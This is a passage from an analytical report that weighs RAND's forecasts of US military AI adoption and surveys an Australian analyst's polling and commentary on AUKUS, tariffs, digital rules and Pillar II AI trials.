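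RAND's prediction was about "most mission-support AI", so one successful system doesn't confirm it, and there are three years left to run. Maven also no longer fits neatly in the mission-support category. An official at US Central Command said in 2024 that Maven's software had helped to find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria that February, with people checking the results. Mistakes in that work can kill, and the pace is fast, so by RAND's four factors this use is close to operational AI.

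Nobody can yet confirm the forecast that operational AI will arrive after 2029, but a sudden spread of autonomous weapons before then would refute it. The most direct attempt at such a spread was Replicator, a programme announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline. Hegseth has since promised the forces hundreds of thousands of small drones by 2027. Even if they all arrive, the total will be weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because a person can steer a small drone by remote control from launch to impact. The forecast depends on how many of them can find their way or pick out a target without help, under jamming and in large numbers, and the department has published no such figure.

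The forecasts have so far been right about the order. Office tools reached the most people, Maven came next and autonomous weapons are still behind. The dates were roughly right too. This is a modest success, because some of the officials RAND interviewed already expected that order and five-year windows leave plenty of room for error.

### Did general-purpose models overtake the study?

A more serious objection is that the forecasts came roughly true for reasons the researchers did not foresee. Tarraf and colleagues described deep learning as "somewhat artisanal", with a separate system for each task, trained on examples that people had labelled. Developers of large language models instead train one model to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, which requires no human labels, and then adjust it to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a contract, write code or answer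 questions about a regulation.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model of this kind, in February 2019, while the study was under way. The far more capable GPT-3 came out five months after the study was published. The researchers mentioned recent progress in language processing, but listed its uses as machine translation and document sorting. A planner who relied on their account would have focused too much on labelling data and building models in-house, and too little on how to buy a general model and control its use.

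The study's caveats partly excuse its forecasts. It warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict, and that future methods might not depend on large training sets in the same way. A footnote suggested that transfer learning, in which a system reuses on one task what it learned on another, might eventually solve the artisanal problem, which is roughly what happened. The researchers also limited their forecasts to techniques prominent in 2019, and advised the DoD to keep funding basic research in case better techniques emerged.

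This defence protects the researchers' reputation more than it helps a reader of the forecasts. A forecast limited to the methods of its day cannot be wrong about new ones, but a department planning ten years ahead needs to know about those too. However, the team did expect commercial products to provide much of enterprise AI, and GenAI.mil is a commercial product.

The advice on data has held up better for some applications than for others. A chatbot can draft a letter without the Pentagon's databases, so over a million people could start using one before the department had fixed them. But it can't count the working tanks at a base if the records don't distinguish them from broken ones. General-purpose models made the first useful applications much easier, but the harder ones still need the same data fixed.

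The concern about testing has held up best, and the new models have probably made it more pressing. A tester can show an image classifier thousands of labelled pictures and count its mistakes, but a language model accepts almost any request and can answer the same one in different ways, so there is no complete list of cases to check and often no single right answer. Because one model can serve many purposes, good results on office work are weak evidence that it will rank targets well for an intelligence officer. RAND's researchers based their view on narrower systems, which were easier to test than the ones the DoD now wants to field within a month of release.

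## What has the Sydney analyst said about technology, AUKUS and the alliance?

The Sydney analyst writes mostly about American politics and public opinion of the alliance. He has no known report or article on AI or AUKUS Pillar II. His comments on technology are scattered across opinion polls, short press quotes, two articles on Australian universities and a podcast. His employer's website often gives only a sentence or two of a press quote, which shows his conclusion but little of his reasoning.

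### Polls on AUKUS and the alliance

*State of the United States* (Jackman, Mondschein and colleagues, 2022) draws on a survey of Americans and Australians that the USSC ran in December 2021. Mondschein wrote the chapter on alliances and AUKUS with Simon Jackman, a political scientist who then ran the centre. They reported that 53 percent of Americans considered Australia an ally, behind only the United Kingdom at 61 percent, while 51 percent said the same of Canada.

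The survey also asked Americans whether each of six alliances made the US more secure, less secure or neither. No more than 12 percent answered "less secure" for any of them. But for every alliance except the one with Japan, the most common answer was "neither", chosen by around half or more. Mondschein and Jackman concluded that most Americans were unsure what their alliances were worth. That slightly overstates the result, since some who answered "neither" may have been sure that an alliance made no difference.

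The poll's question on AUKUS did not name the partnership, which the three governments had announced three months earlier. It asked whether the US should share military technologies, including those used in nuclear-powered submarines, with a close ally. Respondents were randomly given either Australia or Japan as the example, and 35 percent agreed for Australia and 31 percent for Japan. The largest group in both cases had no opinion or didn't know.

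The four-point gap is weak evidence that Americans trusted Australia more, because the margin of error on the difference would be about six points if about 500 people saw each version. The question also grouped submarines with all other military technology, so the answers can't show what people thought of the kind of work Pillar II covers. They also can't show how many Americans had heard of AUKUS, although Mondschein and Jackman titled the chart "What's AUKUS?"

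In its next poll, the United States Studies Centre (2022) found that 58 percent of Americans said the alliance with Australia made the US more secure, up from 44 percent in December 2021. Russia's invasion of Ukraine between the two polls may explain part of the rise. By August 2025 the figure was 50 percent.

In an interview with Sky News Australia about a 2023 poll he co-wrote, Mondschein said that most Australians aged 18 to 34 were unsure whether AUKUS made Asia safer. He thought the government had "a lot of work to do" to bring them along. The United States Studies Centre summarised the interview in *Young people really unsure about AUKUS*.

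In August 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,070 Australian adults online for *The Albanese-Trump summit* (2025), a United States Studies Centre paper that Mondschein wrote with his colleagues Samuel Garrett and Ava Kalinauskas. Only 27 percent said the government had properly explained why Australia needs nuclear-powered submarines. Still, 44 percent opposed cancelling AUKUS, while 17 percent supported cancelling it.

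In the same survey, 42 percent of Australians said the alliance made their country more secure, down from 63 percent in 2022, but only 17 percent wanted to withdraw. Mondschein's explanation, in the United States Studies Centre's *Australians are no fans of Donald Trump*, was that people dislike Trump but can see that "there aren't really many alternatives to the alliance."

That reading is plausible, and 47 percent did say that Australia needed the alliance more than ever. But many Australians could at least imagine an alternative. *Allies and partners poll 2025* (Garrett, Kalinauskas and Mondschein, 2025) reported the same survey alongside polls in the US, Japan and India. It found that 73 percent of voters for the governing Labor party, and 48 percent for the conservative Coalition, supported a foreign policy independent of global powers.

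A news story on NZCity compared the 17 percent support for leaving in 2025 with 37 percent in 2023. Some of the apparent drop may come from the wording, because the 2023 question asked about withdrawing if Trump won again and the 2025 question had no such condition.

The centre polled Australians again in May 2026. Garrett and Kalinauskas (2026) wrote about the results without Mondschein, and nothing credits the poll to him. In the United States Studies Centre's *Where do Australians stand on their most important ally* (2026), 15 percent wanted to withdraw from the alliance and 75 percent wanted deeper security ties with other middle powers. Most Australians seem to want more partners in addition to the US, which fits his explanation fairly well.

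### Would AUKUS survive a change of president?

In July 2024, during the Republican National Convention, Mondschein told the news site Crikey that AUKUS was secure whoever won the election, because the partners had already "Trumpified" it by making it "advantageous to the US", according to the United States Studies Centre. Earlier that year, Trump had called Australia's ambassador in Washington, Kevin Rudd, "a little bit nasty". Mondschein told the broadcaster SBS that he expected more remarks like that but thought the substance was "trending pretty positively", according to the Centre's summary. He credited Rudd with detailed work in Congress on the legislation that AUKUS needed.

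The published quote doesn't list the terms he had in mind. Two are easy to identify from a later United States Studies Centre brief: American submarines will rotate through Western Australia from 2027, and Australia will buy American submarines before it builds its own with Britain.

The second Trump administration started much as he expected. Hegseth held his first international meeting with Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, on 8 February 2025 and backed AUKUS. But on 11 June the Pentagon began a 30-day review of the submarine plan. According to RANE's *U.S. Review of AUKUS Pillar I Puts Pact on Shaky Ground* (2025), the review put the deal in jeopardy, but Washington was more likely to revise the plan than scrap it. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary who ran the review, was a known sceptic. He had also said in March that Washington should "do everything we can to make this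 work", according to Axios' *Consider these factors as the Pentagon dissects AUKUS* (2025).

The 30-day review lasted months. The Japan Times (2025) reported that in October a Pentagon nominee, John Noh, told senators the department was still checking whether AUKUS fitted Trump's "America First" policy and whether American shipyards could support it. In the August poll, 40 percent of Australians thought Trump would probably cancel AUKUS and 16 percent disagreed. Trump has since renewed his commitment to it. In May 2026 Hegseth met his Australian and British counterparts in Singapore and announced a new joint project under Pillar II.

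So Mondschein was right that AUKUS would survive, but his reason is weaker. An agreement with such obvious advantages for the US should not have needed a long review to show that it served American interests. The reviewers were worried about a drawback his quote left out, that each submarine sold to Australia is one fewer for the US Navy unless the shipyards build faster. Pillar II doesn't have this problem, and Shephard Media's *US to review AUKUS submarine partnership* described Colby as a supporter of it. The "Trumpified" argument is therefore probably stronger for Pillar II, which Mondschein has said less about than the submarines.

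When Trump reaffirmed AUKUS, it was still uncertain whether Australia would get its first submarine in 2032, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Trump reaffirms AUKUS but doubts linger on submarine timeline*. Mondschein commented on the difficulties with that schedule, so he doesn't treat the agreement's political survival as proof that the submarines will arrive on time.

### Tariffs and digital rules

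He commented most directly on technology policy between the November 2024 election and Trump's inauguration. Australia was restricting social media and planning to make American platforms pay for local news, and officials in both countries warned that Trump might respond with tariffs on Australia's $33 billion of exports to the US. In the United States Studies Centre's *Trump may use tariffs to hit back at PM's tech crackdown*, Mondschein pointed out that people around Trump, such as J.D. Vance, agreed with regulating big technology companies but still wanted American firms to have "unfettered access to the global economy."

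Mondschein warned that Republicans who attacked Google and Meta at home would object if a foreign government, including Australia's, did the same. The warning was useful because an Australian minister might have assumed otherwise.

Events soon supported him. The Australian plan was a levy that large platforms could offset by signing deals with news companies. The government announced it in December 2024 and paused it two months later, after Trump threatened countries that targeted American technology firms, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *When the levy breaks* (2025). Information Age's *Not the act of a friend* reported that in April 2025 Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff on all Australian exports, and a US government report listed Australia's existing news bargaining rules as a "significant" trade barrier.

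It is harder to show that the digital rules raised the tariff. Australia got the lowest rate on offer, 10 percent, while some countries got four times as much, so it would probably have faced that rate anyway. Despite the pressure, the Australian Treasury revived the levy in November 2025, at 2.25 percent of Australian revenue for search and social media platforms that earn more than A$250 million a year in the country, according to the University of Sydney (2025).

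### Turning research into products

Mondschein has written at more length about why Australian universities produce good research but few commercial products. His first article on this, The Conversation's *Our unis are far behind the world's best at commercialising research* (2021), came out on 4 May 2021 with two business academics, Rajat Roy and Vik Naidoo, as co-authors. They made three proposals:

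- Attract venture capital and large companies that do a lot of research. Their model was Israel's Yozma programme, in which the government put up 40 percent of the money that private investors raised between 1993 and 1998.
- Train academics to think commercially, starting with doctorates done partly in industry, as in France and Denmark.
- Set up one national office to help universities license their inventions, so that each doesn't have to run a full office of its own.

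They blamed companies as well as universities, because Australian companies spend less on research than companies in most rich countries. One of their comparisons is misleading. They compared the A$2 billion in annual sales from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's inventions with the A$1.1 billion that the top-earning Australian university received from foreign students, but the first figure is product sales, and a university usually gets only a small share of those.

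The government announced a A$2.2 billion plan in early 2022 that addressed some of the same issues. It included 1,800 industry-linked doctorates and A$150 million for a venture capital firm. It offered standard terms for intellectual property instead of a national licensing office. Most of the money, A$1.6 billion, was to help university projects through the "valley of death" between early research and a commercial product.

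In his second article, the United States Studies Centre's *Will the government's $2.2bn, 10-year plan get a better return*, Mondschein welcomed the plan but put less weight on the money than on academic culture. Universities chase global rankings, which reward publications, so academics have good reason to write papers and little reason to build anything. Industry doctorates might change that by making companies and universities work on the same problem. He cautioned that academics have different motives and that changing their attitudes would be harder than setting up a funding programme.

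This argument matters for Pillar II, which relies on companies and universities for much of its technology. But neither article makes that connection or discusses AI.

### AI and Pillar II

Mondschein has come closest to discussing AI on the *USSC Briefing Room* podcast. In September 2024, as one of its three co-hosts, he interviewed Erik Jacobs, who had worked on energy and science policy in the first Trump administration. The United States Studies Centre's *Former Trump admin official on technology, energy and competition with China* lists the questions: how governments can keep energy supplies secure as AI increases demand on the grid, whether competition with China helps or hurts American innovation, and what the next administration should do. The episode's description doesn't include either man's answers, and a host's questions are poor evidence of his own views.

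In his August 2025 poll, only 6 percent of Australians wanted new technologies such as AI to be the central focus of the alliance, compared with 34 percent for trade and economic ties, 26 percent for regional stability and 20 percent for defence ties. AI is therefore a low priority for the public, but people could put trade first and still support working on AI.

The AUKUS governments have done more with AI than public interest would suggest. In April 2023 the three countries ran a trial in Britain in which uncrewed vehicles detected and tracked military targets. They retrained the AI models in flight and swapped models between countries, according to a 2023 explainer from the United States Studies Centre. In July 2025 they used AI for the first time on an Australian P-8, a submarine-hunting patrol aircraft. The algorithms helped the crew process large amounts of data from sonobuoys, floating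 sensors that listen for submarines. The partners have also put jointly developed AI models on robotic systems to show how the systems could disrupt a landing from the sea.

David Nockels, who runs Pillar II for Australia, gave this account of the recent trials in June 2026, in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar*. He was answering critics who say that Pillar II has delivered nothing in five years, and he said much of the work is classified. His examples refute the strongest version of that criticism, but they are demonstrations, and he gave no figures on how well the algorithms performed or how many aircraft now carry them. The joint project announced in Singapore, to supply equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, may be a better test because deliveries are due to begin in 2027.

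Other people at Mondschein's centre have written about this in detail. Jennifer Jackett wrote the technology chapter in the same 2022 volume as his chapter on alliances, and Olivia Shen is another of the centre's specialists. Sophie Mayo wrote a brief on AI and autonomy for Pillar II, which the United States Studies Centre summarised. She recommended an AUKUS version of Replicator, the American drone programme, and closer work with a US network that uses AI to combine battlefield data. She also suggested that the partners hold one of their innovation competitions on protecting military supply lines.

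A United States Studies Centre explainer on Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that Australia follow much of the plan, but predicted friction over Australia's news bargaining and social media rules. Mondschein had made a similar point some months earlier when discussing tariffs, but he was talking about big technology companies in general and did not mention AI.
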